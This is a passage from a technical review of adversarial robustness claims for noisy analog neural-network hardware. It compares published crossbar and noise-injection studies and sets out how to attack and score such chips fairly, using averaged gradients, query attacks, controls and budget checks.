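Unless the update reuses the attack's noise draw, the attack's perturbation is independent of the noise that determines the training loss. On average, that loss is then no larger than the expected-loss objective, and it can be much smaller if the attack is poor.

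### How a weak inner attack leads to obfuscated gradients

Each weight update lowers the loss on the images that the inner attack produced. The network can lower this loss by becoming robust or by making the inner attack fail, and the training loss is the same in both cases.

When the attack reads the gradient only once per step, noisier gradients weaken it. Suppose a pixel's mean gradient is as large as the standard deviation of its noise. One read then gives the right sign with probability 0.84, and a single full-size step moves the pixel by 68% of the budget in the harmful direction on average. If training makes the noise five times stronger, the average movement drops to 16%. The training loss falls as if the budget had shrunk by about three quarters, although the mean gradient has not changed. At this higher noise level, an attacker can restore the average movement to 68% by averaging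 25 reads, or raise it to 95% by averaging 100.

On analog hardware, the device sets the size of the errors, but the weights determine how strongly those errors disturb the gradient, so training can still find this shortcut. A network that uses it should resemble one trained with a smaller budget, with higher accuracy on unaltered images and lower accuracy under an averaged attack.

Averaging *n* draws in the inner attack makes the network less likely to learn the shortcut, because the noise must be √*n* times as large to mislead the attack equally often, and stronger noise also raises the loss on the training images. The known-noise objective instead keeps one draw throughout the attack, which makes the network deterministic, so fresh noise cannot corrupt the gradient. This takes no more computation than ordinary adversarial training, but the network has to resist a stronger attacker than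 fresh noise allows, which may reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose how much noise to add. In their main version, every weight *v* in a layer becomes

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta ,$$

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Training adjusts the factor α together with the weights. The team trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255, giving equal weight to the loss on original and attacked images.

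Without adversarial training, α fell below 0.01 in every layer, presumably because noise only made the training images harder to classify. With adversarial training, noticeable noise remained in the first five layers, where α ended between 0.05 and 0.77. This worked only when the inner attack included the noise. When it did not, the noise in one layer grew to almost six times the spread of its weights, and accuracy under PGD was only 18.11%.

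The table compares the successful version with ordinary adversarial training.

| Network | No attack | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Adversarial training with noise, noise on during testing | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| The same network, noise off during testing | 85.48% | 31.45% |

The noise appeared to add almost 7 points under attack. But with the noise off, the network was nearly 8 points worse than one trained without noise, so the weights themselves had become less robust. The same was true for six of the seven network sizes the team tested.

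Rakin and colleagues denied that obfuscated gradients were the main cause. Their defence showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and it still beat ordinary adversarial training when PGD took 100 steps. The 100-step result is weak evidence because PGD with a fixed step size keeps moving a noisy pixel back and forth. In the earlier example, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the average shift settled at 47% of the maximum, and further steps could not increase it.

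Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran the missing attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained noisy ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten-step PGD, first with one noise draw per step and then with 25. The results at a budget of 4/255 are below.

| Network | No attack | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
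| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Noise in the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Averaging turned a gain of almost 10 points into a loss of more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, including six transformers, and every one was less robust under averaged PGD than its noiseless counterpart. A defence can therefore pass the five-point checklist even when its apparent gain comes from noisy gradients. The team recommends adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but warns that even this may not catch every case.

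The noisy networks were also about 4 points more accurate without an attack, as expected from training at a smaller budget. Popovic and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that attacks each image with a single step. The shortcut should work best in this setting because there are no later steps over which the noise could cancel. Their result does not rule out that noise would help a network trained against a stronger inner attack.

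### Adv-BNN, and a repair

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li et al., 2018) combines adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and each run draws new weights. An extra term in the loss keeps the distributions close to a fixed Gaussian. This term approaches infinity as a standard deviation approaches zero, so training cannot remove the noise as it did in the non-adversarial version of Parametric Noise Injection.

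Liu and colleagues trained on the expected loss over random weights, which is the right objective when noise is redrawn on every forward pass. But the inner attack and the evaluation sampled the weights only once per PGD step. They argued that one sample is enough because the steps together act as stochastic gradient ascent on the expected loss. They reported CIFAR-10 accuracy 14 percentage points higher than with adversarial training, when both were attacked with a perturbation budget of 0.035 (about 9/255).

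In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, with gradients averaged over many weight draws. He also tuned the baseline better and retrained Adv-BNN against the averaged attack. Every attack ran for 150 steps, and more steps did not make the attacks stronger.

| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
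|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged inner attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the averaged attack, the original Adv-BNN was no better than the network without noise at 0.035 and slightly worse at 0.07. It was also 6 points more accurate without an attack, which again matches the pattern of a smaller effective budget. Retraining with the averaged inner attack removed this 6-point advantage and raised accuracy under the averaged attack at 0.07 from 8.6% to 13.4%.

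Noise may therefore help a little if the inner attack is strong enough. The retrained network beat the network without noise by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 at the larger one, though Zimmermann thinks the choice of training settings might explain this lead. Against the retrained network, the attack with one draw fell short of the other attack by even more than before, almost 18 points at 0.07. So averaging during training improved the network without making its gradients any easier to use.

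### Adversarially trained networks on simulated crossbars

In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks adversarially on digital hardware, without device errors, and then moved the finished weights to simulated crossbars. They used the medium-error and high-error crossbars from the group's earlier work and the same simulator, so the errors were purely systematic.

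The study uses a narrow ResNet and one four times wider for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The team trained every network once on unaltered images and four more times against 50-step PGD, at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They then generated attack images on the digital network and ran them on the crossbars, so none of the attacks accounted for the hardware. The table gives the accuracy of the narrow networks, measured on 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100.

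| Data and training budget | PGD budget | Digital | Medium-error crossbar | High-error crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No attack | 84.55% | 80.45% | 75.98% |
| | 2/255 | 69.42% | 69.04% | 66.26% |
| | 8/255 | 16.20% | 24.12% | 27.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 6/255 | No attack | 75.22% | 70.91% | 69.27% |
| | 2/255 | 67.25% | 64.84% | 62.88% |
| | 8/255 | 37.69% | 41.31% | 42.20% |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | No attack | 59.81% | 52.72% | 45.55% |
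| | 2/255 | 42.52% | 41.85% | 37.06% |
| | 8/255 | 7.73% | 12.72% | 14.52% |
| CIFAR-100, 6/255 | No attack | 49.00% | 39.25% | 33.33% |
| | 2/255 | 41.39% | 34.13% | 29.46% |
| | 8/255 | 20.12% | 19.97% | 18.21% |

For the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, the high-error crossbar lowered accuracy by 8.6 points without an attack and by 3.2 points under PGD at 2/255, but raised it by 11.6 points at 8/255. Tao and colleagues conclude that the hardware helps when the attack budget exceeds the training budget. Attacked images within the training budget resemble the training data, so on those images the crossbar's inaccurate arithmetic only reduces accuracy. Larger attacks produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and the mismatch between the digital network and the crossbar weakens these attacks.

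A simpler account fits the numbers about as well. Let *a* be the digital accuracy on some set of images. Suppose the crossbar spoils a share *p* of the correct answers and happens to correct a share *q* of the wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$q(1-a) - p\,a ,$$

which is positive when *a* is below *q*/(*p* + *q*). For the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, the two PGD results on the high-error crossbar correspond to *p* = 0.12 and *q* = 0.16. These values predict a loss of about 7 points without an attack, close to the measured 8.6, and a gain whenever digital accuracy is below roughly 58%.

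This account also explains why the CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 gained nothing at 8/255, although the attack exceeded the training budget. With a hundred classes, an answer changed by the crossbar's errors is rarely correct, so *q* is small and digital accuracy must be very low before the crossbar can help. The gain at large budgets may therefore arise mainly because the images were made to fool a different network. An attacker who ran the attack on the crossbar could look for perturbations that the crossbar's errors do not undo.

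Nobody knows how much of the 11.6 points such an attacker would remove. Roy and colleagues tested an ordinary network on the same high-error crossbar and removed most of the apparent gain by including the hardware in the attack. Tao and colleagues mention this result but did not repeat the test on their adversarially trained networks.

Stronger adversarial training gave more robustness than crossbar noise for about the same loss of accuracy. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 6/255 has 75.22% accuracy on digital hardware, almost the same as the network trained at 2/255 and run on the high-error crossbar. Under PGD at 8/255 it keeps 37.69%, compared with 27.79% for the crossbar network, and this advantage doesn't depend on the attacker ignoring the hardware. Tao and colleagues recommend choosing the training budget and the crossbar together, because on the high-error crossbar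 the CIFAR-100 network trained at 2/255 matched or beat those trained at higher budgets under PGD at up to 6/255, although those results also come from attacks made on the digital network.

Gains were larger under the Square attack, reaching 20 to 30 points at 16/255. For the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, accuracy under Square at 8/255 rose from 57.14% to 67.26% on the medium-error crossbar. The attacker again queried only the digital network, so Square's early stopping probably inflates these gains, and they are even weaker evidence of robustness than the PGD results.

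### Matching the crossbar with Gaussian noise

To test whether any error of the same size would help as much, Tao and colleagues measured the difference between crossbar and digital outputs in every layer on 1,000 images. They then took the networks trained at 2/255, ran them digitally, and added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to each layer's outputs. The attacker ignored this noise as well. The largest gain was 3.65 points with noise matched to the medium-error crossbar and 4.78 with noise matched to the high-error one. When the noise also matched the mean of the error, the gains were almost the same, at 3.53 and 4.85 points. According to the team, the noise gave about half the gain that the crossbars did.

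Tao and colleagues infer that crossbar errors have properties that random noise lacks. The shape of the error distribution is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that robustness did not depend on the type of injected noise. Correlation between errors is a more likely explanation, because the next layer adds up many outputs. Independent errors largely cancel when added, whereas a crossbar's errors can all have the same sign. In a sum of 576 values, as in a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels, errors with the same sign add up to 24 times as much as independent errors of the same size.

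The crossbar may thus simply have disturbed the network more than the matched noise did. The experiment matched the size of the error in each layer, but not how much that error lowered accuracy without an attack. Lammie and colleagues matched their noise types by accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer.

### Why adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy

Adversarial training made the networks lose more accuracy on the crossbars. On the medium-error crossbar, ordinary networks lost 3.4 points on average and adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the high-error crossbar, the average losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. The narrow CIFAR-100 network trained at 4/255 lost the most, at 20.12 points. Tao and colleagues describe the loss as twice that of ordinary networks, but these averages give factors of 1.8 and 1.6.

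The most direct evidence of the cause is the signal-to-noise ratio in each layer, the strength of the layer's output relative to the error that the crossbar adds. In the later layers it was mostly lower after adversarial training. Tao and colleagues also computed four theoretical measures of noise stability on the digital networks:

- The layer cushion compares a layer's output for a real input with the largest output that its weights would allow. A low value means that noise passes through the layer relatively well compared with the signal. In the later layers of the CIFAR-10 networks it was lower after adversarial training.
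- The interlayer cushion does the same for the path between two layers. Between the last two convolutional layers of the narrow CIFAR-100 network it averaged 0.1325 after ordinary training and 0.1304 after training at 4/255.
- Activation contraction measures how much a ReLU shrinks the values entering it. It was lower after adversarial training, which the team reads as a weaker ability to filter out noise.
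- Interlayer smoothness compares how well the signal and added noise pass between layers. Ordinary networks had much higher values, meaning that they favoured the signal more.

These results do not all matter equally. The bound on noise sensitivity is the inverse square of the cushion, so the difference in interlayer cushion raises the bound by only about 3%. The result for activation contraction is ambiguous, because a ReLU that shrinks its input less also preserves more of the signal.

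Tao and colleagues attribute the pattern to sharp minima. In their account, adversarial training leads to weights around which the loss curves strongly, so errors that act like changes to the weights raise the loss more. They base this on earlier studies of the adversarial loss and do not measure curvature themselves. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results of Stutz and colleagues, who found that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones have flatter robust losses.

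Another possible explanation is that a network can resist attacks well without tolerating device errors well. Of the two linear classifiers in the previous section, the one that was harder to attack tolerated less weight noise, and adversarial training favours classifiers of that kind. In a deep network, the distance to the decision boundary is roughly the lead of the correct class divided by the gradient of that lead. Training can increase this distance while reducing the lead, if the gradient shrinks by a larger factor, but a smaller lead leaves less room for hardware errors. If those errors shift the lead with a standard deviation of 1, an input with a lead of 2 is misclassified about 2% of the time, and an input with a lead of 1 about 16% of the time.

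Some of the extra loss is probably avoidable, because the networks were trained without crossbar errors. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, injecting slightly more noise at test time lowered a network's accuracy to chance, and only training with noise restored it.

### Images that fail on noisy hardware

In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), from the same university, studied individual images instead of whole networks. They measured each image's loss curvature, which is how much the gradient of the loss changes when every pixel moves slightly up or down at random, and sorted the images by curvature into ten equal groups. They then simulated phase-change hardware with 9-bit converters, programming and read noise, and drift, and counted the images that the digital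 model classified correctly but the analog model got wrong.

| Network and data | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 97.76% | 99.3% |

The ImageNet result is of little use because the simulated hardware had no compensation and made nearly every answer wrong. In the other cases, images with high curvature failed far more often. These images also tended to be blurred, partly hidden or unusual.

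This is weaker support for the sharp-minima explanation than it seems, because Tao and colleagues refer to curvature in the weights, while Sharma and colleagues measured curvature in the input, and only in ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training usually makes the loss less curved around each image. If input curvature caused the failures, then adversarially trained networks should do better on analog hardware, but those of Tao and colleagues did worse.

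The lead of the correct class can reconcile the two results. For two classes and a ReLU network, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss at an image is approximately

$$p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2 ,$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct class, *m* its lead and ∇ₓ*m* the gradient of that lead. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Within one network, high curvature therefore mostly picks out images with a small lead, which any hardware error can easily tip over. Adversarial training reduces the gradient, so it can lower the curvature while leaving more images with a small lead. Repeating the measurements on adversarially trained networks, with the lead recorded for each image, would test this explanation.

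### Adversarial training with device errors in the loop

Tao and colleagues kept the hardware out of training, but other teams have included it. The University of Tokyo's *Adversarial training*, a short research summary, describes networks trained adversarially with simulated write variation in their weights. It reports that device errors improve robustness without extra hardware and that the injected variation keeps accuracy high. The summary includes no accuracy figures and doesn't specify an attack, so readers cannot tell whether the robustness would hold against an attacker who averages over the errors.

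Cherupally and colleagues combined adversarial training with noise measured on resistive-memory chips. The combination gained up to 25 points under their transfer attack, but adversarial training alone could account for most of that gain. Their work also shows that such training need not be tied to one chip. With unaltered images and 4-bit weights, a network trained and tested with noise from three chips reached 91.22% accuracy, compared with an average of 90.88% for networks trained and tested with noise from a single chip. The difference is within the variation between runs, so covering several chips did not measurably reduce accuracy.

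Measured noise also makes the inner attack harder to get right. The noise that Cherupally and colleagues measured includes rounding by a 3-bit converter, so a gradient-based inner attack would need BPDA. BPDA's gradients are biased, and averaging over noise draws does not remove the bias. The network could then learn to exploit this bias, just as it can exploit noise when the inner attack uses a single draw.

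## How to test a noisy analog defence fairly

A weak attack misses harmful images, so it makes a finished chip look robust, just as it misleads training. Evaluators of digital defences have rules to prevent this. According to Du and colleagues, the standard guidelines call for exact gradients wherever possible, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls for attacks designed for the particular defence. The AutoAttack package supplies a fixed set of strong attacks. But testers have to adapt these rules for an analog chip because it has its own errors, changes over days and cannot run backwards.

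### What the attacker can use

The first decision is how much access the attacker has, because a result at one level of access says little about the next.

| The attacker has | The attacker can | Claim that a test at this level can support |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights only | Compute gradients on a digital copy | The chip resists attackers who ignore its hardware |
| A hardware model as well | Simulate many chips of the design | The chip resists images made for its design |
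| Another chip of the same design | Query and measure that chip | Attacks do not spread from chip to chip |
| The target chip and its internal signals | Measure its weights, record layer inputs, repeat reads | The hardware itself makes the network robust |

Many real attackers fall between these levels. For example, a customer of a remote service can query the target chip but may not have its weights or internal signals. Roy and colleagues therefore specify separately whether the attacker has the weights, the output scores, the values between layers and a crossbar model, which is more precise than calling an attack "white-box" or "black-box".

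An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the true robust accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's access increases. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack with more access is faulty, and the tester should report the lower figure.

Even a strong attack is a poor test of a defence if the attacker knows too little about it. In one test by Guesmi and Shafique, a ResNet kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the attacker did not know about the defence's filters. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate the model would be against an attacker who did.

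The tester also has to establish how the product turns reads into an answer. If the answer is a vote over nine reads, the attack should try to change the outcome of that vote, and each answer requires nine passes through the chip.

### Fitting and checking the hardware model

A tester with full access starts by measuring the chip. Lammie and colleagues estimated the stored weights from their products with random inputs, drawn from a clipped Gaussian distribution. Most layers receive quite different inputs, because after a ReLU none are negative and many are zero. A model of the chip that fits the random inputs well may be less accurate on real images, so the tester should check it on those too.

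The check can also separate predictable errors from random ones. The tester sends the same input to a crossbar *R* times, averages the outputs and compares them with the model. If *D* is the typical (root-mean-square) difference and σ is the standard deviation of a single read, the part of the error that repeats is about

$$\sqrt{D^2 - \sigma^2/R}.$$

With σ = 3 converter steps, 25 reads and *D* = 1, the repeating part is 0.8 steps. An attacker could learn this part, so a simulation should not treat it as random noise.

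The gradient needs a separate check. Du and colleagues compared their recomputed gradients with exact ones, and they differed by only about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. A chip has no exact gradient to compare with, but the tester can check whether the approximate gradient predicts the chip's behaviour. One way is to move every pixel by 1/255 along the gradient's sign, calculate how far the correct class's lead should fall, and measure how far it does fall. If the lead varies between reads with a standard deviation of 1, then 100 reads before the move and 100 after it measure the fall with a standard error of about 0.14, so a predicted fall of 0.5 would show up clearly. If the chip responds much less than predicted on most images, the likely cause is a biased backward pass, which more reads will not fix.

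Testing other types of analog hardware requires different models. In *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the errors of analog photonic networks as a built-in defence. Someone testing such a network would have to model optical components instead of memory cells, but could keep most of the procedure.

### The gradient attack

The main attack is BPDA, which runs its forward passes on the chip and uses the fitted weights in its backward pass. A second version can run entirely on a differentiable model of the chip. Its gradients are also biased, but differently, so it may succeed on images where the first version fails.

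AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences. It runs two forms of PGD with adaptive step sizes, averages every gradient over 20 random draws, and leaves out the Square attack. It needs a network that software can differentiate, so the tester has to wrap the chip in code that supplies the BPDA gradient. The tester should also average the loss, because it is noisy on a chip and the attack uses it to track progress and set when to shorten its steps.

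An attack does not always need to adjust its step size as it runs. Against a defence that purifies inputs with a diffusion model, Du and colleagues measured 42.75% accuracy under AutoAttack's self-adjusting form of PGD and 41.76% under ordinary PGD with steps of 2/255, both with 20 draws. But that defence is software, and on a noisy chip it is safer to try several step sizes.

Twenty draws may be too few or more than necessary. The agreement between single reads gives a first estimate. Guesmi and Shafique measure how well two filters' gradients agree by the square of the cosine of the angle between them. The plain cosine *c* between the gradients from two reads of one image is more convenient here. If the noise is independent between reads, the average of *n* reads has a cosine with the true mean gradient of about

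$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-c}{n\,c}}}.$$

When the cosine similarity *c* between two noisy gradient reads is 0.1, a single read has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the mean gradient. Averaging 20 reads raises this to 0.83, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96. This calculation accounts only for noise, because a bias shared by all reads would not lower *c*.

The estimate is only a starting point. The test is to repeat the attack with more reads per step, for example 1, 5, 20 and 100, until robust accuracy stops falling. Small changes in accuracy may only reflect the choice of images. If two versions of the attack give different outcomes on 10% of 1,000 images, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a further fall of half a point is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

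Attacks that divide the same number of reads differently across steps are also worth comparing. Fifty steps of 20 reads and 1,000 smaller steps of one read both take 1,000 passes per image, and either could be the stronger attack.

The accuracy curve may flatten because the gradient is biased or the reads share slow noise, even if the chip is not robust. The gradient check above should reveal a serious bias. To reduce shared noise, the tester can read all the images once before reading any of them again. At the 12 milliseconds per image estimated earlier for a small ResNet on the phase-change chip, a set of 1,000 images would put 12 seconds between two reads of the same image.

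### Images meant for many chips

An attacker who wants one image to work on many chips needs to average gradients at each step over several simulated chips as well as over fresh noise. The attack should also use its whole perturbation budget instead of stopping just past the decision boundary.

The tester has to evaluate the finished adversarial images on chips that were not used in the attack, and the number of those chips limits the precision of the result. If accuracy under attack varies between chips with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the mean over five chips has a standard error of 1.8 points, and using more images or reads per chip does not reduce it.

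A laboratory with only one chip can partly simulate testing on several by reprogramming it. Reprogramming gives the chip new programming errors, so the same images can be tested on what is nearly a new device. Reprogramming does not change permanent differences between chips, such as converter offsets, so testing on several physical chips is still better.

### Query attacks

Most defences against query attacks add randomness to a model's responses. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that an attacker can overcome this by averaging responses or making more queries. A fair test of a chip therefore has to let the attacker do both.

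To decide how long to attack the chip, the tester can run Square on the digital control network until more queries no longer lower its accuracy, then give the attack on the chip at least as many search steps, with several reads for each comparison. A physical chip that takes 12 milliseconds per run can process 1,000 queries in 12 seconds.

Three changes make Square better suited to noisy hardware:

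- At every step, the attack reads both the current image and the new candidate afresh, so that one lucky score cannot block later improvements.
- It adds reads only when the two averages are too close to call.
- It continues after the first wrong answer until the wrong class leads by a clear margin.

The scores can mislead an attacker without being random. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that alters the returned probabilities in the same way every time, to steer the attacker away from the useful direction without changing the top class. Averaging cannot remove this distortion. But because the classifier's decisions are unchanged, every adversarial image that existed before the defence still works. An analog output layer could distort scores similarly by accident, for example if its converters clip large ones.

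An attack that uses only the predicted label avoids distorted scores but is often less efficient. Fresh noise helps this attacker because the labels from repeated reads of the same input show how far ahead the leading class is, while a deterministic network would return the same label every time. If the lead of the correct class has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and the chip gives the correct label on 80% of reads, the mean lead is about 0.84σ. The attacker can tell that a change to the input is working when this percentage falls, even if the most common label is still correct.

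### Raising the budget until accuracy collapses

The next step is to increase the perturbation budget well beyond the range of interest. Accuracy should fall steadily, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

An attack with a budget of 128/255 can turn any 8-bit image into the same uniform grey. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a chip given that grey image every time can average at most 10% accuracy. This holds for noisy chips too, because the probabilities of the ten possible answers add up to one. If a chip keeps 25% accuracy at that budget, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that must exist, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect as well.

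These large budgets serve only to check the attack, and the tester should not report robust accuracy from them.

### Controls

Robust accuracy on the chip means little by itself, so the tester needs several comparisons:

- *Noise off.* The same trained weights run in exact digital arithmetic and face exact gradients. Any advantage over a network trained without noise then comes from the weights.
- *Noise frozen.* In simulation, the tester draws all the noise once, attacks that fixed network and tests the images on the same draw and on new ones. The difference shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. A physical chip cannot freeze its fresh noise, so this control needs the hardware model.
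- *A digital network with equal accuracy on unaltered images.* Coarser weights or shorter training can lower its accuracy to the chip's level. Each method also changes the network in other ways, so it is better to try two. A comparison on the images that both systems nearly always get right is a useful addition.
- *An adversarially trained digital network.* This shows what the best-established defence achieves on the same task, and at what cost in ordinary accuracy. Running the same network on the chip shows whether the hardware adds anything to it.
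- *Unaltered images read twice.* The rate at which the answer changes between reads shows how much apparent attack success is ordinary noise.

The last control takes almost no time and matters most for the adversarial success rate, which counts only images that were right before the attack. If the chip classifies image *i* correctly with probability $p_i$, an "attack" that changes nothing has a success rate of

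$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

If a quarter of the images in a test set have a probability of 1, a quarter 0.98, a quarter 0.9 and a quarter 0.8, doing nothing has a success rate of 7.3%.

### Scoring random answers

The same test set shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose an attack lowers the four probabilities to 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and all wrong reads of an image give the same class.

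| Score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of single reads | 92% | 55% |
| Majority vote over many reads | 100% | 50% |
| Correct on all of ten reads | 57% | 28% |

The mean suits a chip that classifies each image once, and the vote suits one that combines many reads. The third score applies when an attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs only one error. That score is low even without an attack, so reporting only the 28% would make the attack look far more damaging than it was. The tester should also use the chosen score for the unaltered images and the digital controls.

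Du and colleagues found a similar effect in software. Increasing the number of random draws from one to 50 raised the diffusion defence's accuracy under one kind of attack from 70.00% to 77.65% and lowered it under another from 43.53% to 41.76%. With more draws, a vote is more likely to settle on whichever answer is already more common.

Single draws also make results hard to repeat. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one draw per image and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws.

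A common mistake is to test the image after every attack step and count the first wrong answer as a success. An image that the chip classifies correctly on 99% of reads would then count as broken 63% of the time after 100 steps, even if the attack had no effect. Du and colleagues re-scored images from an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and found 61.57% accuracy with 50 draws, while the original DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, because Du and colleagues also corrected problems in existing implementations and the two evaluations may have used different images.

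The finished images should be saved and scored with new reads that the attack did not use. Choosing which image to save raises the same issue. If the attack reads the loss once at each of 50 steps and keeps the best, and the steps are actually equally good, the chosen image will on average look about 2.2 standard deviations better than it is. It may still be a reasonable choice, but it needs a fresh score. Separate scoring also takes little time. For one of the defences that Du and colleagues tested, it took 27 seconds per image, while the full evaluation took 13 minutes.

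### Keeping drift out of the comparison

An analog chip's behaviour can drift slightly during a long test, which affects comparisons between earlier and later results. The simplest protection is to test attacked images, originals and controls in random order, so that drift affects them all equally. Repeating a fixed set of about 100 unaltered images every hour shows whether the chip's ordinary accuracy has changed. If the product corrects for drift with scaling factors, the test should use them too.

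Because drift slows down, a test that starts a day after programming also sees much less of it than one that starts within minutes.

Claims about how well a defence works later need to be tested with new attacks. Adversarial images made on Monday may fail on Friday only because the chip has changed, and an attacker with access on Friday would make new ones. The tester should therefore fit the weights again and repeat the attack at each age of interest, perhaps an hour, a day and a week after programming. Lammie and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks can't be corrected for these changes unless the attacker knows exactly when the chip was programmed. Reprogramming the chip during a test creates new fixed errors, so results from before and after should be treated as if they came from different chips.

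### What a fair test costs

An attack on 1,000 images with 50 steps per image and one read per step takes 50,000 passes through the chip. With 20 reads per step, it takes one million. The table adds the other main parts of the procedure and converts passes to time at 12 milliseconds each.

| Part of the test | Chip passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 read per step | 50,000 | 10 minutes |
| PGD, 20 reads per step | 1,000,000 | 3.3 hours |
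| PGD, 100 reads per step | 5,000,000 | 17 hours |
| Scoring originals and attacked images, 50 reads each | 100,000 | 20 minutes |
| Square, 1,000 search steps, 25 reads of both images at each | 50,000,000 | 7 days |

These times leave out moving data on and off the chip, which could well take up most of the total time in a laboratory set-up. The attack also needs a backward pass in software for every read, but a graphics processor can do this quickly for a small network. Testing five perturbation budgets multiplies the time for each attack by five.

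Most of the time saved comes from running the slow parts on fewer images. A hundred images are enough to find roughly how many reads PGD needs, and Square on a hundred images takes 17 hours instead of a week. The tester can also skip images that an earlier attack has already broken, once new reads have confirmed the result. These run times are reasonable by the field's standards, since Du and colleagues report that a 100-step attack on some purification defences can take several days in software.

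### The published studies side by side

The table compares the designs of the main analog studies. "Repeats" means the system gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so the attacker has no fresh noise to average.

| Study | Errors | What the attacker used | Averaging during the attack | Queries per image | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Systematic, simulated | Digital network; crossbar model, right or wrong | Repeats | 500 or 1,000 on the digital network, 30 on the crossbar | Digital network; existing defences |
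| Bhattacharjee and Panda | Systematic and fixed, simulated | Software network; mapped network | Repeats | No query attack | Software network; several crossbar sizes |
| Cappelli and colleagues | Hidden optical matrix and rounding | Synthetic gradients; a random substitute matrix | None described | Up to 15,000, on a simulated optical layer | Ordinary network; each component separately |
| Tao and colleagues | Systematic, simulated | Digital network | Repeats | 500 or 1,000, on the digital network | Digital and adversarially trained networks; matched Gaussian noise |
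| Huang and colleagues | Fixed converter errors, simulated | Digital network; copied weights; another chip; the target | Repeats | No query attack | Several error sizes |
| Cherupally and colleagues | Measured chip noise, redrawn in simulation | Substitute network | None described | Transfer attack only | Ordinary and adversarial training |
| Lv and colleagues | Fixed variation, simulated | The individual chip's deviations | Repeats | No query attack | Same attack without chip data; adversarially trained network |
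| *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* | Stuck devices, simulated | Ideal network | None described | No query attack | Training without faults; mismatched fault rates |
| Lammie and colleagues | All types, on a physical chip and a model of it | Chip model; then measured weights and internal signals | None described | Varied | Digital accelerator; software networks; single noise types |

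Averaging over reads would have made no difference in five of the nine studies, because the simulated hardware did not add new noise on each read. Averaging matters most for Cherupally and colleagues and for Lammie and colleagues, whose systems did add new noise on each read, but neither group describes using it. None of the nine studies appears to report how often unaltered images change class between reads.

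Lammie and colleagues used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, for the attacks they ran on the chip itself. Repeating their PGD attack on these images with 50 steps and 20 reads per step would take one million passes, the same number as in the compute example.
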